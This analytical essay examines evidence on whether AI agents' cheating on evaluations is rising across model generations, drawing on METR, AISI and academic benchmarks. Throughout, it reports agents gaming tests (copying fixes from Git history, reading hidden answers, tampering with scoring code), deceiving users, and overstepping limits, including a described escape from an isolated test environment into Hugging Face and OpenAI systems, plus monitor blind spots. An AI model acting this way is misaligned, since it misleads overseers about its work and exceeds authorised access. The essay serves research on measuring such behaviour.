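In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of whether AI agents inside the leading companies could escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. The report covers the companies and their agents together, so its findings can't be attributed to any single model.

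METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by breaking out of its restricted environment. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

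METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to complete it. Some of these actions were egregious, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. That fits the o3 results, where the model broke rules to get the score it had been asked for and had no evident further aim.

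METR also reports a minimum rate of cheating, including hacking the evaluation, among agents' apparently successful runs on long tasks. Online summaries of the report put that minimum at 16% for tasks that take people more than eight hours. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.6% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is a share of all runs, successful or not, on tasks of every length. If agents appeared to succeed in half of their long runs, 16% of the successes would be 8% of the long runs.

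A share of apparent successes also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and o3 made many of those on RE-Bench. But the Frontier Risk Report's figure, that at least one in six apparent successes involved cheating, is more useful for judging how far to trust a reported success on a long task.

### The published figures together

The table puts these results next to Sol's. A dash means that the sources named above give no figure.

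| Model | Date of result | Task set | Cheating reported | Horizon, cheats as failures | Horizon, cheats as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | June 2025 | RE-Bench | 5 runs, total unknown | – | – |
| o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | METR's tasks | Observed, no count | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | All task attempts | Roughly 1% | 1.5 hours | – |
| o3 | June 2025 | HCAST | 0.7% | – | – |
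| o3 | June 2025 | RE-Bench | At least 30% (calculated) | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR's tasks | "Many cases" | 2.3 hours | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 3.6% (14 of 385 runs) | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | – | About 12 hours (Smith) | – |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | – | 5.7 hours (Smith) | About 13 hours (Smith) |
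| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | – | At least 16 hours | – |
| Agents at four companies | May 2026 | Tasks over 8 hours | At least 16% of apparent successes (second-hand) | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Highest detected rate of any public model on ReAct | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

Only three of the models have both horizons. The ratio of the higher to the lower is about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol. The ratio isn't a cheating score, so the increase from GPT-5.4 to Sol doesn't mean that cheating rose tenfold.

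### Why the ratio is not a cheating rate

The ratio measures how much METR's estimate depends on the cheating runs. A cheat that fails has no effect on it, because the run counts as a failure either way. A successful cheat changes it very little on a two-minute task but can change it a lot on a 20-hour task. So two models with the same cheating rate can have quite different ratios.

The effect of a successful cheat also depends on how well the model does without cheating. Take runs on tasks of a single length. Let $p$ be the share that are honest successes, $c$ the share that are successful cheats and $\beta$ the slope of the success curve per doubling of task length. METR's logistic formula then gives the ratio $R$ between the two horizons:

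$$\log_2 R = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p+c}{1-p-c} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Each logarithm contains the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. When few failures are left, removing some of them makes the odds shoot up. Suppose three agents each make 100 runs and cheat successfully in exactly 10, with a slope of 0.6:

| Honest successes | Successes with cheats included | Failures left | Ratio of horizons |
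|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 1.6 |
| 85 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 | 99 | 1 | 18 |

All three agents cheated in 10% of their runs, but the ratio for the third is 11 times the ratio for the first. Like the third agent, an agent that can complete nearly all the tasks in the suite has few failures left, so counting its cheats as successes removes most of the evidence about which tasks are too hard for it. The fitted curve then crosses 50% beyond the longest task, at a point that depends on the curve's assumed shape.

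METR had already estimated the limit of what its older task suite could measure. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Even this agent had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR warned that this method overstates the agent's ability because it picks whichever model got lucky on each task and may include some reward hacks. In November 2026, with much longer tasks available, Kinniment and colleagues said in their paper's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

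Estimating the rate of successful cheating from the horizons gives a fairer comparison than the ratio. With a slope of 0.6, GPT-5.4's two horizons correspond to success on 29% and 46% of 16-hour tasks, so it would have had to cheat successfully in about one in six runs of that length to account for the difference. The same calculation gave about half for Sol, or roughly three times GPT-5.4's rate, while the ratios suggest a tenfold difference. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it gives between 4% and 5%, although METR tested that model on the older suite, which had fewer long tasks.

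These estimates rise from model to model and are the closest thing to a series that METR's horizons allow, but they depend on an assumed slope and on second-hand figures for GPT-5.4. All three models come from OpenAI, so the estimates provide no evidence about Claude.

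## The case that each generation cheats more

The estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.4 and Sol rise from one model to the next, but three models from one company could do that by chance. The case for a lasting rise rests mostly on an argument about how companies train coding models:

1. Developers train the models on tasks that automatic tests grade.
2. This training strengthens whatever passes the tests, including cheating.
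3. Stronger models find more ways to cheat.
4. Models cheat more on harder tasks, and developers keep giving them harder tasks.
5. So each generation should cheat more than the last, until developers change the training.

The argument doesn't depend on any model's goals, and it would explain why METR found cheating in models from more than one company. Evidence from outside METR gives good support to the claims about training and fairly good support to the claim about difficulty, but the claim about stronger models is shaky.

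### What the tests reward

A typical training task starts from a real bug in a public code repository. The agent gets the code from before the official fix and tries to fix the bug, and a program then tests the result. As Alibaba's Qwen Team explains in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), these tests check only the final code. An agent that finds the official fix and copies it earns the same reward as one that works out a fix itself.

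Developers have caught agents doing this. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on several kinds of task at once, describes models that earned rewards by taking the official fix from a project's Git history, the record of every change to its code. In other tasks, the models copied finished code from leftover build folders. The developers then deleted the revealing history and the folders.

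Tests can also reward code that is plainly wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct fix in a case the task description covered. A reviewing model judged about half of those differences harmless and judged 60 of the 873 solutions (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One of these checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. The agent learned by imitating the solutions, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which ones it imitated.

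OpenAI has found cheating in its own training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after a security incident in July, describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent reached the original through a flaw in its testing interface, copied it and received a high reward. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the full technical report, adds that agents learned to do this when their intended tools were missing or broken.

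### Models with more of this training

If this training teaches models to cheat, models that have had more of it should cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four families of tasks: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing scattered records. Each family has six steps. An agent can do every step honestly, but it can also take shortcuts of the kind that ordinary test setups leave open. In one log search, the honest route takes about eight tool calls, but o3 found the grader's index file and copied the answers from it in two calls.

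The prompt contains nothing about cheating or testing. A set of fixed rules scans each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including tampering, reading leaked answers and faking the output of a skipped step. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, 47 of the flags were right.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Each model has 240 scored steps and 35 longer chains of steps, so V3 had roughly two exploits and R1-Zero had 38, a difference far too large to be luck.

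The breakdown by task family is harder to trust. Each family has about 70 observations, so a single exploit would be more than 1%, yet V3's four rates are all between 0.4% and 0.8%. Thaman also notes that the siblings differ in everything that happened after their initial training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. R1-Zero is also an extreme case, because most commercial models get a good deal of training in safety and helpfulness as well.

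*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made a similar comparison with four pairs of open models. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking. The paper's suite has eight settings, three of which involve coding. In one setting, an agent has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty, and the agent can pass the check by inventing a summary. In another, the agent can only meet its sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

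The second model in each pair is the first with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning. It gamed the task more often in all four pairs, at rates 32% to 170% higher than the first model's. The 32% increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the models having learned to game tasks largely from coding. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, because the first models often got stuck in the more complicated settings before they could game the task.

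Apollo Research and OpenAI have tracked the change within a single training run. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late snapshot of o3 from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and others that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

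| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. Users never got this version of o3, so the percentages don't describe the released model.

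The effect also shows up in small models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that after a coding model with about seven billion parameters was trained on a task with a loophole, its rate of exploiting tests rose from 0.04 to 0.41. These rates come from problems that differed from the ones in training and required a different trick, so the model had learned something more general than a single exploit.

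So cheating can rise during a model's training. That alone doesn't make it rise from one generation to the next, because developers can close loopholes before they train the next model.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

Stronger models are better at finding exploits on request. Rajan asked two Claude models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the much newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. But a model that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted.

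In some tests, stronger models cheat more. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed coding agents for up to 30 rounds to raise their score on data whose answers were in the agents' workspace. Agents cheated in 403 of 1,326 runs. Across the 13 agents, the rank correlation between ability and cheating was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. GPT-5.4 cheated in 97.1% of its runs.

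The correlation is strong, but it comes from only four model families. Part of it is due to the Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which rarely or never cheated. The GPT models cheated in 61% of runs and the Claude models in 27%, so the cheating rate also depends a lot on the developer.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

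*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming projects and compared their scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, the reverse of the pattern expected if each generation cheated more. But the gap also includes honest failures, which weakens the evidence that stronger models cheat less. A poor programmer can write code that passes the simple visible tests and fails the complicated hidden ones without cheating.

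Thaman's results better separate ability from cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in two Claude models, but didn't measure whether rates rose with capability. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but calls the results on frequency mixed. MIRI has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down a rise in cheating.

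### Hard tasks

The evidence that models cheat more on harder tasks is more consistent. Each step in Thaman's benchmark has a harder version with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each Claude increase could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

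Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied what agents do when cheating can't work. The 20 tasks come from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times in a sealed environment. They could read the code but not change it, they had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits (saved changes) from the Git history. The study therefore counts attempts to find the answer, at three levels of severity:

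- **Low:** looking for the fix in later commits or online.
- **High:** digging through Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to.
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests, or probing the boundaries of the test environment.

Nearly every model tried at least one of these, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Cheating attempts clustered on the tasks where a model's results varied most between runs, which Gui takes as a sign of difficulty. Models never tried to cheat on two trivial tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

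The severity scale measures how far an agent strayed from the project more than how much harm it could do. Listing a folder of system files counts as critical, for example, though Gui accepts that one group of such searches, in a task about a failed build, was ordinary engineering. Variation between runs is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a task that every model always fails shows no variation.

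Gui believes the behaviour is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer, not a sign of intelligence. This fits the evidence fairly well. Different models used similar sequences of commands where there was nothing to find, and the Maco-RL models earned rewards in training with the same kind of Git search. But Gui had no access to the training of the models he tested, and a stuck human programmer who didn't know the Git history was clean might well search it too.

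The study includes no OpenAI models because the GPT series wasn't compatible with its harness. Gui doesn't rank the models that were tested, but they include two pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 made attempts only on the failed-build task, while Kimi K3 made attempts on three others. MiniMax's M2.7 and M3.1 Flash made attempts on the same nine tasks. With so few runs, neither pair is strong evidence about whether newer models cheat more.

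Training on harder tasks can also encourage cheating. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that shortcuts start to beat honest attempts earliest on hard repositories, where agents rarely find a valid solution. If developers give stronger models harder tasks to keep them learning, they may reward more cheating.

In testing, though, difficulty produces a rise only if the tasks get harder as fast as the models improve. On a fixed set of tasks, more of them are easy for a stronger model, so it has less reason to cheat. METR ran GPT-5.4 and Sol on the same suite, so if difficulty were the only factor, Sol should have cheated less. By rough estimates it cheated more, so something else, such as training or persistence, would have to explain the rise.

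### The July 2026 incident

A model's cheating rate doesn't measure how serious its cheating is. A new model could cheat less often than its predecessor but do much more damage when it cheats.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents found a way out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the benchmark. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

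On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models that took part were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it described the unnamed model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. The August report attributes the main break-in to this prototype, which was comparable in scale to Sol. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

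The details fit the argument about difficulty well. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. The grader checked only the answer, so the later break-ins gained them nothing.

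OpenAI writes that the reward hacks it sees have become more complex as models have become more capable, and this incident is far more serious than o3 tampering with a timer. But it provides almost no evidence about how often each generation cheats, because there is no rate to compare with an earlier model's and the two models involved date from about the same time. They were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

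### From a mechanism to a trend

A mechanism that predicts a rise doesn't show that one has occurred. This argument is also hard to refute. It predicts a rise only until developers change the training, so its supporters can explain any fall by assuming the training changed.

A better test compares successive models from one company on the same tasks. Thaman's benchmark allows this for OpenAI and Anthropic. So does Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain measured how many points models lost on a set of real bugs when Cursor restricted web access and removed the Git history, where agents could find the official fixes. Some of the loss may come from blocking honest uses of the web.

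| Source | Company | Measure | Results, older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | OpenAI | Exploit rate | GPT-4o 0.9%, o1 6.8%, o3 11.8% |
| Thaman | Anthropic | Exploit rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0% |
| Jain | Anthropic | Points lost | Claude Opus 4.6 0.3, Opus 4.7 4.3, Opus 4.8 9.1 |
| Jain | OpenAI | Points lost | GPT-5.4 3.8, GPT-5.5 3.4 |

The cheating rate rises at every step in two of the four sequences. The increase from GPT-4o to o1 coincides with the move to reasoning models, as expected if the training argument is right. The increase from o1 to o3 is less certain, because chance could just about explain the difference between about 19 exploits and 32.

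A single model's apparent cheating can also vary widely between tests. In Gui's sealed environment, Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged searches were in the failed-build task, and it never tried the blocked network. At Cursor, however, an auditing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Prompts may partly explain the difference, because Cursor saw more such attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

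The strongest evidence against the argument is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had zero exploits. Zero exploits in about 275 observations is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, but that is still far below o3's rate, so a strong model doesn't have to cheat much. Both models' rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, so the original tasks may have been too easy for them. Even on the harder versions, however, Sonnet 4.5's rate was only 1.8%, compared with 8.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may have changed something in its training between those two models, but Thaman's data aren't enough to identify what.

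## The case that the rates cannot be compared across models

Thaman and Cursor could compare models because each of them gave every model the same tasks. METR has tested models as they came out, mostly to measure their capabilities, using the tasks, harness and monitors it had at the time. So METR's results may show that several models cheat, and that Sol cheats a lot, without showing a trend.

A detected cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model:

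$$\text{detected rate} = \sum_k w_k \, c_k \, s_k$$

- $k$ stands for a type of task, such as short HCAST tasks or long research tasks.
- $w_k$ is the share of runs on that type of task.
- $c_k$ is how often the model really cheats on it, given the prompt, harness and budget.
- $s_k$ is the share of that cheating that monitors and reviewers catch.

A trend in models' behaviour would be a trend in $c_k$, but METR publishes at most the total. METR has also changed its tasks and monitors since 2025. A different prompt can change $c_k$ even if the model stays the same.

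### A changing mix of tasks

METR adds harder tasks because the old ones become too easy for newer models. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs on tasks shorter than eight hours and in 20% on longer ones. Its overall rate would be 2.6% on METR's older suite, where 14 of 170 tasks were long, and 3.6% on Time Horizon 1.1, where 31 of 228 are long. On a set of only long tasks, it would be 20%.

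The change of suite has a limited effect in this example. Even if the agent cheated only on long tasks, its cheating rate would rise by about 65%, because the share of long tasks grew by that much. The rise could be larger if the new long tasks are easier to cheat on than the old ones. But METR also fixed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack, which should lower rates. The change of suite could therefore hide a real increase in cheating or produce an apparent one.

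METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, in January 2026. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some were too far behind the best models to matter much. The new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the capability figures are somewhat comparable across the two suites. Cheating rates for the same 14 models on both suites would help show whether the same is true of cheating.

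Sometimes METR doesn't use the full suite. For its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, published 17 days before the one on Sol, METR (2026) picked 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. It didn't find one, and Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR's summary gives no cheating rate, and a rate from those 38 tasks would probably have looked high compared with one from all 228. So although METR evaluated these two leading models in the same month, we can't tell which cheats more.

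### One sentence in the prompt

METR acknowledges that prompts and task wording can affect how often it observes cheating. The independent replication of its o3 result gives some idea of how large the effect can be.

The replication used the RE-Bench task of speeding up a fine-tuning script. The faster script must still produce nearly the same model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as a reference version. The obvious cheat is to copy the reference weights and skip the training. A software engineer ran o3 on the task ten times. Another model judged the transcripts and found cheating in all ten.

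The engineer then tried several changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Result with o3 |
|---|---|
| None | Cheated in 10 of 10 runs |
| A note that it can't just copy the reference model and must train its own | No improvement |
| A full rewrite by Anthropic's prompt optimiser, with copying explicitly forbidden | No improvement |
| A warning that any attempt to cheat means disqualification | Cheated in 3 of 10 runs |
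| A casual request from a colleague who is about to go to lunch | Back to cheating |

The engineer added the warning about disqualification because o3 sometimes described the task as a game or competition. In the seven honest runs, o3 tried real ways to speed up training, such as turning off a memory-saving feature that slows training down.

If the warning had no effect, a difference as large as 10 in 10 against 3 in 10 would occur only about three times in a thousand. The size of the effect is much less certain, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The engineer chose this task because it was the most hackable, ran a version of RE-Bench that METR had adapted to Inspect, and checked the judge on only a few examples. The results therefore show that a prompt can have a large effect, but they don't establish how large the effect would be across a whole suite.

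It's also hard to predict which wording will work. METR had already asked o3 not to cheat on the same task, with almost no effect. If two evaluators each added a sensible line about cheating to their instructions, one might see cheating in every run and the other in a third of runs.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can respond differently to the same words. OpenAI says models that misbehave as Sol does tend to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. If so, a prompt that leaves some rules unstated would make Sol look worse than a model that infers them, and a prompt that states every rule might reverse their ranking. Neither prompt is the correct one, though the one with unstated rules is probably closer to how people give instructions.

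### Harness and token budget

METR doesn't use the same harness for every model, and it adjusts the harness when a model fails for spurious reasons. This makes sense for measuring capability, because a model shouldn't get a low score for struggling with an unfamiliar tool. But it means that models may work under different instructions and with different tools, both of which can affect how often they cheat.

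The hundredfold effect that OpenAI found on ExploitGym suggests that the harness and system prompt can matter a great deal. That setting was extreme because the alternative was an agent with reduced safeguards, so METR's harnesses probably differ from one another much less. Still, METR's published time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from a harness designed for long tasks. If the model's 3.6% cheating rate came from the same harness, METR's claim about Sol may not include that model, because the claim covers only ReAct.

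METR also limits the time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) each run can use. After the runs, staff check whether the model had enough tokens. METR's post doesn't give the limit for Sol.

A larger budget gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. If an agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step of starting to look for the hidden answers, it would do so in about 5% of 100-step runs and 18% of 400-step runs. Newer models can work usefully for longer, so their runs may contain more cheating even if they are no more inclined to cheat at any one step. But a tight budget could also encourage cheating if an agent takes a shortcut because it is running out of tokens.

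### What the detectors miss

In 2025, METR compared its two methods of detecting cheating, a search for unusually high scores and a language-model monitor, and found that each missed cheats the other caught. METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of reward hacking, and thought a much more accurate monitor was feasible.

A better monitor raises the detected rate even if models don't change. The old monitor caught two of the three cheats that the score search had found, and the monitor METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of known cheats. If those figures are right, a model that cheated in 3% of its runs would have a detected rate of 2% under the old monitor and nearly 2.9% under the new one, an increase of more than 40%. But METR's cross-check of the old monitor covered only three cheats, so the monitor's true catch rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.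 A rate as low as 9% is unlikely, but it would mean that the change of monitor alone raised the detected rate tenfold.

METR staff also search harder for cheating where they have already found some, as they did on RE-Bench after a suspiciously high score led them to a cheat. If another model had tried to cheat just as often but never got a high score, METR would have had no reason to look. Searching this way exaggerates the difference in measured cheating rates between a model that cheats successfully and one that tries and fails.

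Newer models' cheating may be more likely to escape notice, even with better monitors. METR found that cheating can be easy to recognise when the model explains what it is doing. When it doesn't, reviewers may need to know the task well and read the code carefully, and METR warned in 2025 that it might one day lose confidence in its manual reviews. However, METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought and described the misbehaviour as fairly overt, which suggests that Sol's detected rate is closer to its true rate than o3's was.

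*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known exploits in the test, so a program can check whether an agent used one. The count doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement, and it can be compared with the count for a model tested next year. But the program checks only for the planted exploits, so an agent that finds a different one can still escape notice. The paper also examines agents that carry memory from one game to the next. METR's six runs per task are independent, so its rates don't cover an agent that remembers an exploit from an earlier attempt.

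### What reviewers count as cheating

METR's 2025 monitor had to judge whether an agent meant to cheat, but the definition in METR's 2026 post on Sol doesn't mention intent. If an agent forgets that a library function is banned and uses it, this meets the 2026 definition as long as it raises the agent's score. In 2025, METR left out a whole task because it couldn't tell forgetting from cheating. Its reviewers may still make the same judgements as before, but the published definition doesn't require them to.

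Such cases haven't disappeared as models have improved. METR noticed that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. When a model breaks a subtle rule, a reviewer has to decide whether it misunderstood the rule or ignored it, and may be less willing to believe that a more capable model misunderstood. Reviewers could therefore count behaviour as cheating in 2026 that they would have counted as a mistake in 2025.

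A single cheating rate also combines different kinds of cheating, which makes models harder to compare. Suppose one model tampers with the scoring code in 5% of its runs and another reads hidden answers in 5% of its runs. If METR locked the scoring code against changes, the first model's rate would fall to zero and the second's would stay at 5%. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the first model had become honest. The best-known examples from o3 involve tampering with the scoring code, and the two METR describes from Sol involve finding hidden answers. Separate rates for each kind of cheating would show whether models had moved from one to the other, perhaps because developers or evaluators had closed some of the loopholes.

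### METR's evaluations after Sol

METR doesn't appear to have published a comparable cheating rate for any model since Sol. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has only one entry after Sol, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The list omits METR's summaries on Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, but those don't give a comparable rate.

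METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. METR says its summary does not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 has particular alignment properties.

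Any cheating rate from five tasks would be hard to compare with Sol's. But the speedrun resembles the RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated in every run, since the agent has to make training faster in both. If METR published how often each model cheated on the speedrun, those rates could form a useful series of their own.

METR's text first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. In its summary there, Anthropic cites outside testing as consistent with its view that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. The evaluation was meant to assess how close the model is to replacing them, and METR didn't need a cheating rate for that.

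METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 next, in November, and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Again, the evidence concerns capability and comes from a much narrower set of tasks than Sol's.

The tasks in METR's capability update of 20 November differ even more from the tests METR ran on Sol. In the update, Kinniment and colleagues present evidence from public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, models in one task designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

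Newsroom America's account doesn't mention cheating. When researchers score a task themselves, an agent has no grading program to alter and may have no hidden tests to read, but it could still cheat by making poor work look good. METR warned in 2025 that training might teach models to convince a judge instead of doing what the user wanted. A monitor designed to catch tampering wouldn't necessarily detect this. A cheating rate on these tasks would therefore measure something quite different from what Sol's rate measures. Matt Putz of METR expects that even capability trends will remain difficult to establish on work that is hard to check.

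### How much of Sol's result these problems explain

METR's claim about Sol avoids some of these problems because it compares models on one harness. METR's staff have also seen the unpublished rates and know how they changed their methods, and they presumably published the comparison because they thought it was meaningful. But the claim doesn't establish that every model had the same tasks, budget and monitors, and without the rates nobody outside METR can check whether the difference is too large for such changes to explain.

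The gap between Sol's results under the two scoring rules is harder to dismiss. Counting cheats as successes multiplied its time horizon by at least 24, compared with about 2.3 for GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. That source is weak, but the two models are more comparable than most pairs in METR's record, because METR used the same task suite for both and added GPT-5.4 to its results page only 11 weeks before it reported on Sol.

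Better detection alone can't easily explain the difference. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, GPT-5.4's horizons imply that on 16-hour tasks it succeeded without detected cheating in 29% of runs and with detected cheating in about 17%. Even if METR's monitors had missed cheating in every one of those apparently honest successes, GPT-5.4 would have cheated successfully in 46% of its runs, slightly below the estimate of about half for Sol.

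How much higher Sol's cheating rate is than GPT-5.4's depends on the measure. As a share of all runs on 16-hour tasks, Sol's successful cheating is about three times as high. But Sol also had many more apparent successes, and cheating accounts for about 54% of them, against 36% for GPT-5.4, so its rate by this measure is only about one and a half times as high. The share of all runs is more useful for judging how often a model cheats, and the share of successes for judging how far to trust an apparent success. Both are higher for Sol, although differences in prompt or harness could account for some of the increase.

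METR could remove one source of doubt without running new tests. It has published thousands of labelled transcripts from earlier models, so it could run its current monitor on the old ReAct runs and have the same reviewers check the results using the 2026 definition. The tasks and budgets would still differ in places, but METR could restrict the comparison to tasks that every model attempted. Even a dozen shared long tasks, at six runs each, would give 72 runs per model, enough to distinguish a cheating rate of one in six from a rate of one in two.

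## The case that newer models cheat less

METR's series ends with Sol, and rechecking its old runs would not add the several models that OpenAI and Anthropic have each released since June 2026. The argument that cheating has fallen starts from the idea that it depends on how a developer trains a model, not on how new or capable the model is. If so, a developer that tries to reduce cheating can succeed, and the figures published since Sol suggest that both companies have.

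AISI, which has tested models from both companies, concluded that cheating depends a lot on training techniques, including alignment training, and "not just raw capability", The Decoder reports.

### Three OpenAI models on AISI's tasks

In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a model looks for a hidden "flag", a piece of text that proves it has broken into a system. AISI counts a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for several models, each with 475 runs. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

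| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |

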